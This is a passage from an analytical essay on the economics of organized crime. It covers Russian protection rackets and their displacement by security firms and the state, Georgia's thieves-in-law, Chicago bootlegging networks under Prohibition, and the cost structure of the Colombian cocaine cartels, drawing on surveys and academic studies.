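Roofs also replaced courts in disputes between firms. Before two companies signed a contract, each asked whom the other worked with, and their roofs arranged a meeting, or *strelka*. Each roof checked that the men on the other side belonged to the gang they named, and guaranteed its own client's good behavior. If one company then failed to pay, the roofs met again to agree on compensation. They could also fight it out, but a long war mostly hurt the businesses that paid them. A company with a good case could still lose if its roof was weak.

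So much depended on a gang's name that leaders could rent it out. The working units, called brigades, paid into a common fund and followed certain rules in return for the right to use the name. In one case a young man killed the manager of a St. Petersburg airport for $500 and permission to introduce himself as a member of the Murmansk gang. Alexander Malyshev, the city's most successful leader at renting out a name, brought many small brigades together in 1991 and took a share of their profits. A leader could collect this income even while in prison. Members of brigades that used no established name tended to be killed or arrested, sometimes because a rival had helped the police.

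Gangs rented out their names, much as the Yakuza did, which let them grow without paying or supervising most of their men. Frightening newspaper stories about a gang were also free advertising for every brigade that used its name.

Shopkeepers did not regard rackets as simple robbery. Those in recent contact with a racket rated it 4.6 out of 10 as a problem for their business, lower than official corruption at 5.7. But when Frye and Zhuravskaya asked what rackets did, the main answer was protection from criminals and other rackets. As in Sicily, the sellers of protection as a group created much of the danger.

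### Counting clients and gangs

The interior ministry reported in 1994 that up to three quarters of Russian businesses paid protection money. Surveys give lower figures. In one from 1996 and 1997, 53 percent of business owners and managers admitted making regular payments, and more than a third of those who paid called the sums substantial. In Frye and Zhuravskaya's survey, between 41 and 47 percent of shops in each Russian city had been in contact with a racket in the previous six months, compared with 8 percent in Warsaw. Both surveys counted dealings with legal security firms as well as gangs. So perhaps half of firms paid for protection, and a smaller share, which nobody measured well, paid criminals.

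The official claims about ownership are less reliable. In the same report, the ministry said that gangs controlled or owned 40,000 businesses, without saying which. Volkov cites American researchers who noticed that this was four times the number of medium and large enterprises that Russia had privatized by then, so most of the 40,000 must have been small. In late 1997 the ministry published almost the same number again.

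Another figure seems to have changed meaning as sources repeated it. Volkov writes that, according to a 1995 report by the Russian Academy of Sciences, foreign investors had acquired 55 percent of the capital and 80 percent of the voting shares in private enterprises. *Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (Gans-Morse 2012), relying on an American report, says that criminals had acquired them.

Police counts of gangs rose from 952 in 1991 to 6,743 in 1996. These totals are a poor measure of how strong organized crime was, because a brigade that rented a famous name could count as a separate gang or as part of a larger one. The total could also rise while the important gangs declined. Gans-Morse reports that the number of gangs with connections across regions or abroad peaked before the overall number and then fell faster.

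The Solntsevskaya group is usually considered the largest, but its size depends on what counts as one organization. According to O'Brien's *Organization Attributes Sheet*, Sergei Mikhailov, a former sportsman who had been in prison, founded it in the 1980s, and many of the first members came from the Moscow district of Solntsevo. Fortune's *Biggest organized crime groups in the world* (2014) quotes Varese, who describes ten brigades that work more or less independently. They pool some of their money under a council of 12 people, which meets in different countries and often disguises its meetings as parties.

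Fortune put the Solntsevskaya Bratva's membership at more than 9,000, probably counting loose affiliates, while Wikipedia's article on the group gives about 800. Fortune's revenue estimate of $8.5 billion is harder to believe, because it comes to more than $900,000 per member even with 9,000 members, and to over half of what Calderoni estimated for all the Italian mafias together.

### What replaced the gangs

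Gans-Morse collected surveys of small businesses that show how quickly the gangs lost their place in ordinary commerce.

| Year | Businesses | Contact with protection rackets |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 230 small shops in three cities | Over 40 percent in the past six months |
| 1998 | Shops in the same three cities | Under 25 percent in the past six months |
| 2004 and 2005 | Small businesses in 80 regions | Under 10 percent frequently; another 30 to 40 percent irregularly |
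| 2010 | 105 small businesses in eight cities | Under 8 percent in the past three years |

The surveys asked different questions, and the irregular contacts in 2004 and 2005 make the decline less smooth than it first looks. The worst-hit firms may also have closed before anyone could survey them. But murders of businesspeople in the federal district around Moscow also fell, from 217 in 1997 to 33 in 2005.

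The gangs themselves caused some of the decline. The stronger ones destroyed the weaker ones in the early 1990s, and the leaders who survived had investments that suffered from disorder. St. Petersburg's Tambov gang, for example, acquired a major share of the company that dominated the fuel market in the city and the surrounding northwest.

Legal competitors took many of the remaining clients. A 1992 law allowed private security firms, and by the end of 1997 there were more than 10,000, with about 140,000 employees. The senior staff of the large ones came mostly from the KGB, the police and army intelligence. They charged 15 to 40 percent of a debt to recover it, while gangs charged half, and they often got debtors to pay by showing that they had embarrassing information about them. The early firms still had to deal with gangs on the gangs' terms. When the Moscow firm Alex took over a client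 in St. Petersburg, a local gang threatened the firm by telephone, called a meeting, and finally threw a grenade into its office, but Alex kept the client.

Gangs and security firms overlapped. A leader of the Tambov gang ran one of St. Petersburg's best-known security firms and used it to hire policemen. By some estimates, about 15 percent of security firms in the late 1990s had criminal ties. But a registered firm signed contracts, usually paid taxes and could lose its license, so it had more reason than a gang to avoid violence.

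Police and security officers also sold protection directly. By the late 1990s, observers estimated that gangs held only 10 to 20 percent of the protection market. Law enforcement officers and security firms with official connections held the rest. Officers had more guns than the gangs and could also use the law against people. One businessman said that people who once would have burned down a debtor's shop now paid a fire inspector to close it for a week or two, which was cheaper and safer.

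The courts also became a real alternative. Lawsuits by firms against the tax authorities rose from about 13,000 in 2000 to more than 50,000 in 2008, and by then firms were winning over 70 percent of them. This probably came too late to explain why the gangs lost most of their clients in the 1990s, but it may explain why those clients did not return.

But having courts is not enough. Gans-Morse (2017), in *Demand for Law and the Security of Property Rights*, argues that firms often avoid them and rely on violence or corruption. A young lawyer he interviewed in 2009 said this was changing, partly because companies had begun to keep honest tax accounts and so could sign proper contracts and ask a judge to enforce them. In 1996, hidden sales had kept firms from doing this.

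### Recovery or takeover

The evidence that the Russian state took over the protection business is mixed. In a 2010 survey, Gans-Morse asked 301 firms how likely a firm like theirs would be to use various methods if a competitor tried to seize its property. On a scale from 1 to 7, hiring lawyers to settle out of court averaged 6.0 and suing averaged 5.7. Using personal connections in the courts averaged 4.3, and asking police officers for private help averaged 3.8. Hiring a security firm averaged 2.2, and going to a gang averaged 1.9.

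The state had largely recovered its ability to make firms pay their debts. Most lawsuits between firms were about debts and broken contracts, often too small to be worth a bribe. Firms now feared officials. A quarter of those surveyed reported that a government agency had violated their rights when it collected fines or other payments, and nearly 6 percent said the authorities had charged them with crimes they did not commit. The country's leaders set the example in 2003, when the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia's richest man. The best parts of his oil company, Yukos, later passed to a state firm. One campaigner for jailed entrepreneurs said that afterwards every official was looking for his "own little Yukos".

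Volkov warned in 1998 that former officers who sell protection have a hidden interest in keeping some criminals around, because without risk nobody would need their protection. In Bandiera's model, the Sicilian Mafia has the same reason to let some theft continue.

Professional criminals in Russia survived by making deals with these officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that senior criminals could not have lasted without deals with the security services. ENACT's *The Organized Crime Index* now scores the influence of criminals inside the Russian state at 9 out of 10 and the influence of mafia-style groups at 5.5.

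The war in Ukraine has made the relationship between the Russian state and organized crime closer and perhaps less stable. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2023), a research network, the 2022 invasion almost completely split Russian gangs from their Ukrainian partners, with whom they had dominated international drug routes. The Center for the Study of Democracy's *Shadow Fusions* describes how the Russian government uses criminals abroad for sabotage and to get around sanctions. By contrast, an article in Lawfare argues that the state increasingly looks like the junior partner. Which side has more power is hard to judge from outside, and may differ by region or agency.

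### Georgia's thieves-in-law

Georgia is a clearer test of what a government can do to a mafia. The thieves-in-law were a brotherhood of professional criminals that formed in Soviet prison camps in the 1930s. They were "in law" because they lived by a code, which forbade them to marry, own property, or have anything to do with the state. Members paid into a common fund, much of which supported prisoners. A new thief needed recommendations from at least two existing ones.

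By the 1970s thieves-in-law were protecting black-market businesses outside the prisons, and Georgia had an unusually large black market. Georgia had 2 percent of the Soviet population, but in 2004 about 350 of the roughly 1,000 thieves-in-law in the former Soviet Union were Georgian. During the civil conflicts of the 1990s, many Georgians went to them to settle disputes. In 2003 President Eduard Shevardnadze learned that kidnappers had released United Nations workers only after an appeal to an influential thief. That year, according to openDemocracy's *Georgia's mafia politics of survival*, he admitted that the thieves-in-law had "eaten the country".

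Mass protests forced Shevardnadze out in November 2003. The new president, Mikheil Saakashvili, replaced 17,000 employees of the interior ministry, including many police officers who had protected the thieves. In December 2005 a new law made it a crime to be a thief-in-law, so prosecutors no longer had to connect a boss to a particular robbery or murder. The government also confiscated criminals' property and held the thieves in a separate prison, where they could not control other inmates. The chief prosecutor said that by June 2006 every thief-in-law in Georgia was in prison. Many others had left the country.

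### Why the thieves collapsed

Slade (2012) argues in *No Country for Made Men* that the campaign worked so quickly because the brotherhood was already falling apart. He interviewed police, lawyers and others who knew the thieves, and read police files on 279 of them, about 80 percent of the Georgian thieves known to the police.

The thieves' main asset was their title. Someone with a dispute could go to any thief-in-law, without knowing anything else about him, because the title was a reliable sign of what kind of man he was. It was reliable only as long as it was hard to get. A candidate had to spend years in prison, where other thieves could watch how he behaved, and an impostor would not have been willing to do that.

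When the Georgian state broke down in the 1990s, it stopped sending many criminals to prison, so prison no longer worked as a test. Among thieves who joined after 1991 and whose conviction records appear in the files, 42 percent had never been convicted, compared with almost none of the older thieves.

Competition made things worse, because Georgia was full of armed men, including the Mkhedrioni, a militia of about 4,000 that also sold protection. The number of thieves killed or missing rose from 9 in 1992 to 29 in 1996. A senior policeman told Slade that thieves responded by initiating dangerous young men, because the code would then forbid those men to kill other thieves. Some thieves sold the title. The police believed that one man spent $50,000 to get a recommendation for his brother, and a press report mentioned a price of $300,000.

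The thieves could punish this with a public slap or the loss of the title, but somebody had to investigate the offender and call a meeting. The older men with that authority had mostly moved to Russia, where they had businesses to look after. And as more thieves profited from the title, the others had less reason to protect it. Slade compares this to the overuse of a shared resource, such as a fishery, where everyone takes what he can because he expects the others to do the same. One thief initiated in the late 1990s was later caught trying to steal a bottle of alcohol from a Moscow supermarket. By 2004 only 11 percent of Georgians had a favorable view of the thieves.

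This qualifies the lesson of Sicily. A weak state created customers for the thieves-in-law, but it also created rivals and took away the prisons they relied on to choose and train members. In Russia, Volkov similarly regards the thieves as a product of the harsh Soviet state and the new gangs as a product of its collapse.

In a post for Oxford University Press, Slade goes further, calling these internal problems "the real reason" for the decline, whatever the government did. That seems too strong. Conviction records were available for only 92 of the thieves, and there are no surveys from earlier decades to show how far their reputation had fallen. Thieves in Russia also sold titles, yet they survived. On the other hand, the brotherhood had survived Soviet campaigns against it in the 1950s and 1980s, when its rules were stronger. Most likely, the decay left the Georgian thieves unable to resist,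 but it still took a purged police force and a harsh law to defeat them.

The campaign was more effective at removing the thieves than at ending demand for their services. Jamestown Foundation's *Tbilisi's Long Fight Against Organized Crime Continues* reports more than 100 arrests between November 2025 and February 2026, mostly of the thieves' associates. In several cases, the authorities said, thieves-in-law living abroad had ruled on financial disputes between people in Georgia, and their associates there had enforced the decisions with threats and violence.

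## Mass demand for a banned product: American Prohibition

Criminal groups in the United States grew in the 1920s because the state made a popular product illegal, whereas those in Sicily and Russia grew by guarding lawful property that the state failed to guard. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the production, transport and sale of intoxicating drinks from January 1920 until December 1933. Drinking and keeping a private stock remained legal, but supplying alcohol meant breaking the law.

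### How a ban creates income for criminals

Competition keeps the price of a legal product fairly close to what it costs to make. A ban drives out firms with big plants, bank loans and brands to protect. Customers who still want the product must buy it from people willing to risk prison, who also have to cover seizures, bribes and higher wages.

The price of illegal alcohol has to be high enough to attract every seller the market needs, including those most at risk of arrest, who may have no protection from the police. A seller who has bribed the police can charge the same price with much less risk, so he keeps as profit much of what others need as compensation for that risk. This is prohibition profit, the extra margin sellers earn because a good is banned and lawful competitors are shut out. Much of it goes to people who are good at avoiding arrest, even if they have no particular skill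 at making beer.

Criminals save money by ignoring taxes and regulations. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) suggests that alcohol prices may not have risen very much during Prohibition for this reason. If so, criminals profited more from the number of customers they gained because of the ban than from high prices.

### A gallon of alcohol

The Genna brothers' gang in Chicago gave hundreds of poor families in Little Italy a one-gallon copper still, corn sugar and yeast, and paid them $15 a day to make alcohol in their kitchens. According to the Mob Museum's *Bootleggers and Bathtub Gin*, the alcohol cost the gang 50 to 75 cents a gallon. Speakeasies (illegal bars) paid $6 a gallon, which left the gang at least $5.25, or seven times what it had spent.

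The cost of 75 cents a gallon looks too low to include the families' pay, though. Even with free sugar, a family would have had to make 20 gallons a day to cover its $15, which is a lot for a one-gallon still. The table therefore assumes that the 75 cents covered only materials.

| Family's daily output | Pay per gallon | Materials per gallon | Total cost | Left from the $6 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
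| 5 gallons | $3.00 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $2.25 |
| 10 gallons | $1.50 | $0.75 | $2.25 | $3.75 |
| 20 gallons | $0.75 | $0.75 | $1.50 | $4.50 |

Even at five gallons a day, the gang sold the alcohol for 60 percent more than it cost to make. It had to pay for deliveries, bribes and gunmen out of that markup. Larger stills had higher markups. Commercial stills in New York made 50 to 100 gallons a day for about 50 cents a gallon, and their owners sold it for $3 to $12.

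The bar then added its own markup. A gallon of pure alcohol mixed with a gallon of water made two gallons of something like gin. In *The Shifting Structure of Chicago's Organized Crime Network* (2015), the sociologist Chris Smith describes a woman who sold drinks in her Chicago cottage for 15 cents each in 1923. At that price, and an ounce and a half per drink, two gallons would bring in about $25.

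### How much people kept drinking

Nobody kept sales figures for illegal alcohol, so economists have to infer consumption from the harm it does. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimated that drinking initially fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Drinking was still at about that level just after repeal.

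Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease, are an imperfect measure of how much people drank during Prohibition. The liver partly recovers when a heavy drinker stops, so deaths can fall quickly, but new drinking may take years or decades to kill anyone. Cirrhosis deaths could therefore make drinking seem to have recovered more slowly than it did.

Later work found a smaller effect. Dills and Miron estimated that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent, and Miron concluded in 1999 that it had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Cirrhosis had already declined before 1920, so comparing Prohibition with earlier years can overstate the amendment's effect.

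The economist Clark Warburton found that alcohol purchases may have fallen by 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of prohibition, cites this estimate and adds that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it. By any of these estimates, most of the demand remained in the late 1920s.

Gangs did not supply all the alcohol Americans drank. The law let a household make 200 gallons of wine a year for its own use, and doctors could prescribe whiskey. The Prohibition Bureau estimated that Americans also brewed 700 million gallons of beer at home in 1929, with ingredients sold at grocery stores.

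### Why beer favored large operations

A brewery is much harder to hide or move than a bookmaker's office because it needs large tanks and gives off a strong smell. Beer is also heavy for its value. Johnny Torrio, who organized much of Chicago's beer trade in the early 1920s, charged $50 for a 31-gallon barrel, or about $1.60 a gallon, while the Gennas got $6 a gallon for their alcohol. To make a lot of money from beer, he had to deliver large amounts regularly to bars at fixed addresses.

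Torrio partnered with two other gangsters and a legitimate brewer, Joseph Stenson, and made beer in nine breweries. Reuter's theory would instead predict that he would spread the work over small, movable plants.

Two things made this possible. The law still allowed breweries to sell "near beer" with almost no alcohol, which they made by brewing ordinary beer and then taking the alcohol out, so they could make illegal beer by skipping the last step. And once Torrio had paid the right officials, a big plant was a less risky investment and might even be easier to protect than fifty small ones.

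The protection sometimes failed. After a raid on the Sieben Brewery in 1924, a court sentenced Torrio to nine months in jail and a $5,000 fine, the price he charged for 100 barrels of beer.

Bars and breweries were also easy to threaten, because they could not move. Torrio persuaded Chicago's gangs to divide the city into territories, and in 1924 he supplied all 161 saloons in the suburb of Cicero. Harry Harris, who handled bribes for Dion O'Banion's gang on the North Side, recalled that when the gang found someone else selling liquor there, it told the seller to buy from the gang "or else".

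Trucks and warehouses full of liquor attracted thieves, and the owners could hardly call the police. O'Banion's men once robbed a federal warehouse of confiscated whiskey, and each made about $2,000. A gang strong enough to guard its own deliveries could charge others to protect theirs. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that Torrio collected a percentage on "virtually every pint" of illegal liquor sold in the city, including liquor he never handled. This was surely an exaggeration, since nobody could collect from everyone who made liquor at home, but it suggests how a large seller of beer could come to govern the trade.

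Spirits could be made without big plants. The Gennas could produce them on a large scale in hundreds of family kitchens, and a raid on one kitchen meant losing only a cheap still. But somebody had to supply the families, collect the alcohol and deliver it to the speakeasies, so a gang that could protect regular deliveries again had an advantage.

### The Capone Database

To measure how Chicago's criminal organizations changed, Smith built the Capone Database from 5,001 pages of newspaper stories, tax documents, court testimony, investigators' notes and books. Smith first looked for documents that mentioned Al Capone, Torrio's protégé, who took over from him in 1925, then recorded the other people in them and searched for some of those people too. The database covers 3,321 people, 15,861 relationships of more than 100 kinds, and 1,540 addresses.

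To compare the years before and during Prohibition, Smith kept only criminal relationships, such as paying for protection, owning a brothel together or getting arrested together. In each period, these relationships connected most of the people, directly or indirectly, in one large cluster. Smith treated this cluster as the organized crime network and left out smaller groups, such as bank robbers with no link to it.

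| | 1900–1919 | 1920–1933 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 267 | 937 |
| Criminal relationships | 789 | 3,250 |
| Share of all possible relationships | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Centralization (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Concentration of go-betweens (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Most connected person | Jim Colosimo, 43 ties | Al Capone, 316 ties |

Before Prohibition, the network was a loose arrangement in and around the red-light districts. Owners of brothels and gambling houses paid collectors, who passed money to policemen and aldermen. During Prohibition, the network more than tripled in size and spread across the city and into the suburbs. The average person's ties rose from six to about seven, but these made up a smaller share of all possible ties, only because the network had so many more people.

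The network also became more centralized. The measure adds up how far each person's number of ties falls short of the most connected person's, and divides this by the largest total possible:

centralization = sum of (highest number of ties − each person's ties) ÷ [(people − 1) × (people − 2)]

Degree centralization is 0 if everyone has the same number of ties and 1 if every tie leads to a single person. For the Prohibition years it is (937 × 316 − 6,500) ÷ (936 × 935), or 0.33. The 6,500 is twice the number of relationships, because each relationship is counted once for each of the two people in it.

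Almost all of this depends on Capone. The next most connected men, Torrio and the group's accountant, Jack Guzik, had 68 ties each. Removing Capone from the calculation lowers the score to about 0.07, half the score from before Prohibition. Removing Colosimo from the earlier network hardly changes its score. Smith began the search with Capone, which must account for some of his lead. Torrio's territories are better evidence that somebody was coordinating the trade.

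The growth in size is more convincing, especially because the second period was six years shorter than the first. But better records probably explain some of it. About two fifths of the pages came from the Chicago Crime Commission, a business group founded in 1919, and tax investigations produced a burst of records in 1930. About 26 percent of the Prohibition ties appear to date from that year. Smith states that the figure is nearly 91 percent, but this seems to be a slip, because the calculation divides by the number of people instead of the number of ties.

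The records also show that many people in the alcohol business never joined the network. Women owned or managed 3 percent of the known alcohol-selling addresses in the first decade of the century and 26 percent in the 1920s, but their share of the network fell from 18 percent to 4 percent. Before Prohibition, a woman could buy protection for her brothel if it was in the right district. Once Prohibition began, knowing the right men mattered more. A later article, *Exogenous Shocks, the Criminal Elite, and Increasing Gender Inequality* (Smith, 2020), argues that the expansion shut the most vulnerable people out of the most profitable work.

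Without protection, small sellers could also face severe punishment. The woman who sold drinks for 15 cents, whom newspapers called Moonshine Mary, got a sentence of one year to life after a customer died of wood alcohol poisoning. The Encyclopedia of Chicago describes thousands of families making liquor alongside the large organizations. A ban on a popular product can apparently support a few big groups and many tiny ones at the same time.

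The people in the network needed to trust each other, but few had much in common besides crime. In *How network science unearthed the overlapping relationships of organized crime*, Smith and Papachristos (2016) added family, friendship and lawful business ties to the criminal ones and found that only 10 percent of relationships were of more than one kind. They argue that these few relationships held the network together by connecting criminals to politics, unions and legal business. That is plausible, but the true share may be higher than 10 percent, since investigators had more reason to record a bribe than a friendship.

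Violence was even more concentrated. The database contains 276 violent incidents linked to organized crime, with 334 suspects. About a fifth of the suspects took part in several attacks, and nine of them linked most of the suspects. Those who took part in several attacks were also more likely than other suspects to become victims.

### Partnerships and the size of Capone's income

The historian Mark Haller saw Capone's organization as a set of partnerships rather than a single firm. His *Illegal Enterprise* (1990) gives three reasons why illegal businesses sometimes cooperated. Corrupt police or politicians could impose order on them, the same people often owned shares in several, and some kinds of business worked better with cooperation.

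The details in Smith's study fit this well. Torrio had partners in his breweries. Jack Guzik's brother Harry ran one brothel with his wife and bought another for his sister-in-law to run. The federal government brought separate cases against the leaders Capone, his brother Ralph and Jack Guzik for unpaid taxes on their own incomes.

Smith's numbers cannot show whether Capone was a commander or an investor, because they count every tie equally. A $50 payment to a bribe collector counts as much as corrupting the mayor's office, and a man with shares in fifty businesses would have as many ties as a man who gave orders to fifty managers. If Capone was an investor, his partnerships would help explain how the group got so big. A partner who lives off the profits of a brewery needs less supervision than an employee, and he may bring his own money.

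Popular accounts put Capone's revenue at $60 million to $100 million a year. To take in $60 million from beer alone at $50 a barrel, he would have had to sell 1.2 million barrels a year, or about 100,000 gallons a day. That is twice the 50,000 gallons agents found in 1930 in a Capone brewery behind a car accessory shop, the largest seizure in Chicago up to that time. His sales would have come to about 11 gallons a year for every resident of the city, a market he shared with rival gangs and home producers.

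He also had income from spirits, gambling and brothels. Unnamed police sources claimed that the group's brothels took in $100,000 a week, or about $5 million a year. The Mob Museum reports that Torrio and his partners took in $12 million a year from beer in the early 1920s. That figure is easier to reconcile with an estimate that Torrio's weekly payroll was $25,000, enough to pay 500 men $50 each.

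So total sales in the tens of millions are possible for the peak years, if they include every business in which Capone had a share. But much of that money went to his partners or covered costs. Accounts that put his income at $100 million a year count all of these businesses' sales as his own earnings.

### After repeal

When Prohibition ended in December 1933, brewers and distillers could again borrow money, advertise and take their disputes to court. Drinkers had little reason to buy from gangsters, and most of the prohibition profit on alcohol disappeared.

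The Chicago group also had other income, however. It had made money from brothels and gambling before 1920, and during Prohibition it had moved into racetracks, labor unions and legal businesses such as dry cleaning. According to a Harvard Law School case study, this kind of diversification kept the Chicago and New York groups strong after repeal. Unions and the industries that depended on them became especially valuable.

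Much of what the group had gained from selling alcohol was useful in other businesses. After a decade of profits, the successful bootleggers had capital that other criminals could not borrow. Their reputation for violence and their friends in government were as useful for running a gambling house as for running a brewery. And because the group was a set of partnerships, it could give up one line of business without breaking up the partnerships in others.

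The group also survived the loss of its leaders. Colosimo was murdered in May 1920, Torrio left after gunmen shot him five times in 1925, and Capone was sentenced to prison for tax evasion in 1931. Each time, other men already knew the customers, officials and partners well enough to carry on.

It is harder to say how much the group shrank, because Smith's network stops in 1933 and the bootleggers who went back to ordinary jobs attracted less attention than those who stayed in crime. Repeal probably put many bootleggers out of business, particularly those who sold only alcohol. But according to the Harvard case study, the federal government lacked effective legal tools against the surviving groups until the 1960s and 1970s, some thirty years after repeal.

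## Profit from moving drugs across borders: the Colombian cartels

Cocaine is worth far more for its weight than Johnny Torrio's beer, and one light aircraft can carry millions of dollars' worth. Most cocaine users live far from the farmers who grow coca. In the 1970s and 1980s, groups from two Colombian cities, Medellín and Cali, built enormously profitable businesses by transporting cocaine over that distance. They were cartels in the drug-trade sense, meaning trafficking organizations or alliances. It is less clear whether they were also cartels in the economist's sense, meaning rivals that agree on prices.

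### What a kilo costs at each stage

Coca farmers mostly turn their own leaves into a crude paste, using gasoline and other chemicals. Laboratories purify the paste into cocaine powder, and exporters take it abroad.

The table shows the price of one kilo at each stage of the trade. The older prices come from Chicago magazine (2013) and are for cocaine that Mexico's Sinaloa cartel moved to Chicago. Among the newer prices, the price of paste in the southwestern department of Nariño comes from WOLA (2023), a Washington research group; the laboratory and street prices come from Colombia Reports' *Cocaine trafficking* (2025); and the American wholesale price comes from GeoGarage (2025).

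| Point in the chain | Price in 2013 | Newer price |
|---|---|---|
| Coca paste near the farm | | $375 to $600 |
| Cocaine from the laboratory | $2,200 | $2,269 |
| Colombian harbor | $5,000 to $7,000 | |
| Mexico | $16,000 | |
| Just inside the United States | $24,000 | |
| Wholesale in an American city | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| American street | | $60,000 |

Farmers get about 1 percent of the street price. Colombia Reports values the leaf alone even lower, at $137.50 per kilo of cocaine, because it assumes that a kilo takes 125 kilos of leaf. The 2023 harvest and output estimates in *Monitoreo de territorios con presencia de cultivos de coca*, a survey by the United Nations drug agency (UNODC), imply several times as much fresh leaf. The street price is also at the low end of the range that New England Public Media (2026) gave, $60 to $200 a gram.

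The drug's price rises thirteenfold between the laboratory and the American wholesaler. It only doubles between the wholesaler and the user, but that doubling adds about $30,000, slightly more than all the earlier transport. So a lack of money in the street trade does not explain why the exporters grew large.

In the street trade, many people have to share the money. Selling a kilo by the gram takes a thousand sales, and any of the buyers could be an undercover policeman. Each extra dealer also brings the problems of supervision and informants that Reuter described. An exporter can sell a ton in one transaction involving a few dozen people.

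Almost anyone with a remote plot can grow coca. At least 130,000 Colombian families do, mostly on a small scale, and they sell to far fewer buyers. Exporting, by contrast, takes aircraft, contacts in several countries and a lot of cash. *Colombian Narcotics Organizations as Business Enterprises* (Zabludoff, 1997) reports that delivering a one-ton load in the early 1990s took $3 million to $4 million, and that newcomers could borrow very little of it.

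### How Medellín and Cali grew

The first Colombian exporters sent small amounts of drugs through the Caribbean and sold them mainly to Cubans in Florida. As American demand surged, their loads grew from less than 100 kilos to several tons within a decade. The exporters could build on old smuggling routes, and more Colombians lived in the United States than people from any other South American country.

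Zabludoff reconstructed the exporters' accounts from conversations with police and other officials. He regarded the figures as orders of magnitude.

| Per kilo sent to the United States | Mid-1980s | Early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined cocaine, transport to Colombia and refining | $1,300 | $1,000 |
| Delivery to a transit country | $500 | $500 |
| Smuggling into the United States | $2,500 | $2,500 |
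| Laundering the money | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Staff and other costs | $500 | $500 |
| Price the importer paid | $30,000 | $13,000 |
| Profit | $23,700 | $6,500 |

In the mid-1980s, one drug shipment that arrived could pay for at least four more. The exporters could therefore grow without bank credit, whereas the lack of it kept the New York numbers banks small.

They could also afford to lose a lot of cocaine. Zabludoff's typical exporter sent 35 one-ton loads a year to the United States and lost ten. A lost load cost only about $2 million on average, because police often caught it before the exporter had paid for the expensive part of the journey. Even at the lower prices of the early 1990s, a load that arrived earned $6.5 million. Not counting bribes and guards, an exporter could lose three loads out of four without losing money.

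A small exporter could still go broke if his only load was one of the ten lost. Traffickers could not buy insurance, but they could share space on each other's shipments. Suppose each load has a 10 in 35 chance of being lost, whatever happens to the others. An exporter who puts all his cocaine on one load has a 29 percent chance of losing everything. An exporter who spreads it evenly over ten loads has about a 4 percent chance of losing more than half.

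The exporters shared loads and hired smugglers, so quarrels could easily have broken out over who should pay for a loss. Their rule was that whoever held the cocaine or the money when it disappeared was responsible. Contractors often had to leave assets in Colombia as security, and a new contractor might have to leave a close relative. This system was brutal, but it let criminals enforce contracts across borders without a court.

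Exporters preferred aircraft because faster trips left less time to get caught. They owned air taxi companies, leased planes and airfields, and hid cocaine on scheduled flights. They often dropped a successful route after a few months as a precaution. When American police began watching the Florida route closely, they moved most of their shipments to Mexico and Central America.

Separate people handled buying, refining, transport and laundering, and the manager in charge of one task did not need to know how the others worked. Some groups, mainly from Cali, also had branches of up to 50 people, called cells, in American cities. A cell hired drivers to bring cocaine to a safe warehouse, delivered it to wholesalers, collected the money and passed it to a launderer.

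*Life of a Cell* (1998), a study based on interviews with five former cell managers and section leaders, describes cells with specialized staff, mostly Colombians living in the United States illegally. The cells used threats to enforce a strict code of behavior. The five interviewees were found through the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), so they may not have been typical.

### Big businesses with few employees

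Zabludoff estimated that about ten groups, mostly from Medellín and Cali, handled 60 to 80 percent of the cocaine reaching North America and Europe. Each group sold around $600 million of cocaine a year and kept about half as profit, yet probably had only 100 to 200 full-time employees. More than 100 contractors, some with several hundred people, did much of the work. A pool of about 1,000 freelance pilots, chemists and assassins worked for whoever needed them.

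The Colombian cartels could not fix the price of cocaine. They met to settle disputes and plan how to resist the government, but a wholesaler who thought they charged too much could always buy from smaller exporters. Between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, the price American importers paid fell by more than half. A cartel in the economist's sense would have limited supply to keep the price from falling.

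Some researchers doubt that there were ever giant organizations. Kenney, in *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, describes separate criminal enterprises that kept finding new methods as governments pursued them. On this view, the cocaine trade was a shifting network in which brokers connected small groups, and personal contacts mattered more than any chain of command. Zaitch, in *Cocaine ‘Cartels’ and Colombian Mafiosi?*, is also skeptical of the word "cartel". Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian research institute, holds the older view that the cartels were hierarchical and that looser federations replaced them only later.

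The network account fits the trade as a whole better. It explains why arresting a smuggler or a launderer rarely stopped the flow of drugs for long, because a broker could find another. But some of the evidence for it comes from too late to be much help in judging how concentrated the trade was in 1985. By 2007 the Colombian police had more than 300 "kingpins" on their list of targets, far too many for a trade run by a few cartels, but Medellín and Cali had fallen more than a decade earlier.

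Zabludoff's own account falls between a hierarchy and a network of small traffickers. Each of his core groups had a boss, departments and bookkeepers, but the groups hired from the same pool of contractors and competed for the same customers. His informants were police officers, who may have seen more hierarchy than there was. Still, a few men clearly had enough money to bribe national politicians and pay for private armies, which a network of equally small traffickers could not have done.

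### Regions the state did not govern

A weak state helped the cocaine exporters, but Colombia's location and contacts in the United States probably do more to explain why they were Colombian. The exporters needed places for laboratories and airstrips where the police seldom came. Colombia had plenty of them, but so did Peru and Bolivia, which grew much of the coca that the Colombians bought. Suppliers in those two countries could refine cocaine and sometimes delivered it to market themselves, but they could not manage many large shipments.

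Armed groups filled part of the gap the state left. In 1981, guerrillas kidnapped a woman from the Ochoa family, who were leading traffickers in Medellín, and the city's drug exporters responded by paying for a death squad to hunt kidnappers. Several trafficking groups later had their own paramilitary forces, and some sold those forces' services to other traffickers. In other regions the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army, controlled and taxed the coca trade. It did not need to smuggle anything itself, because farmers and buyers in its territory had nobody else to turn to.

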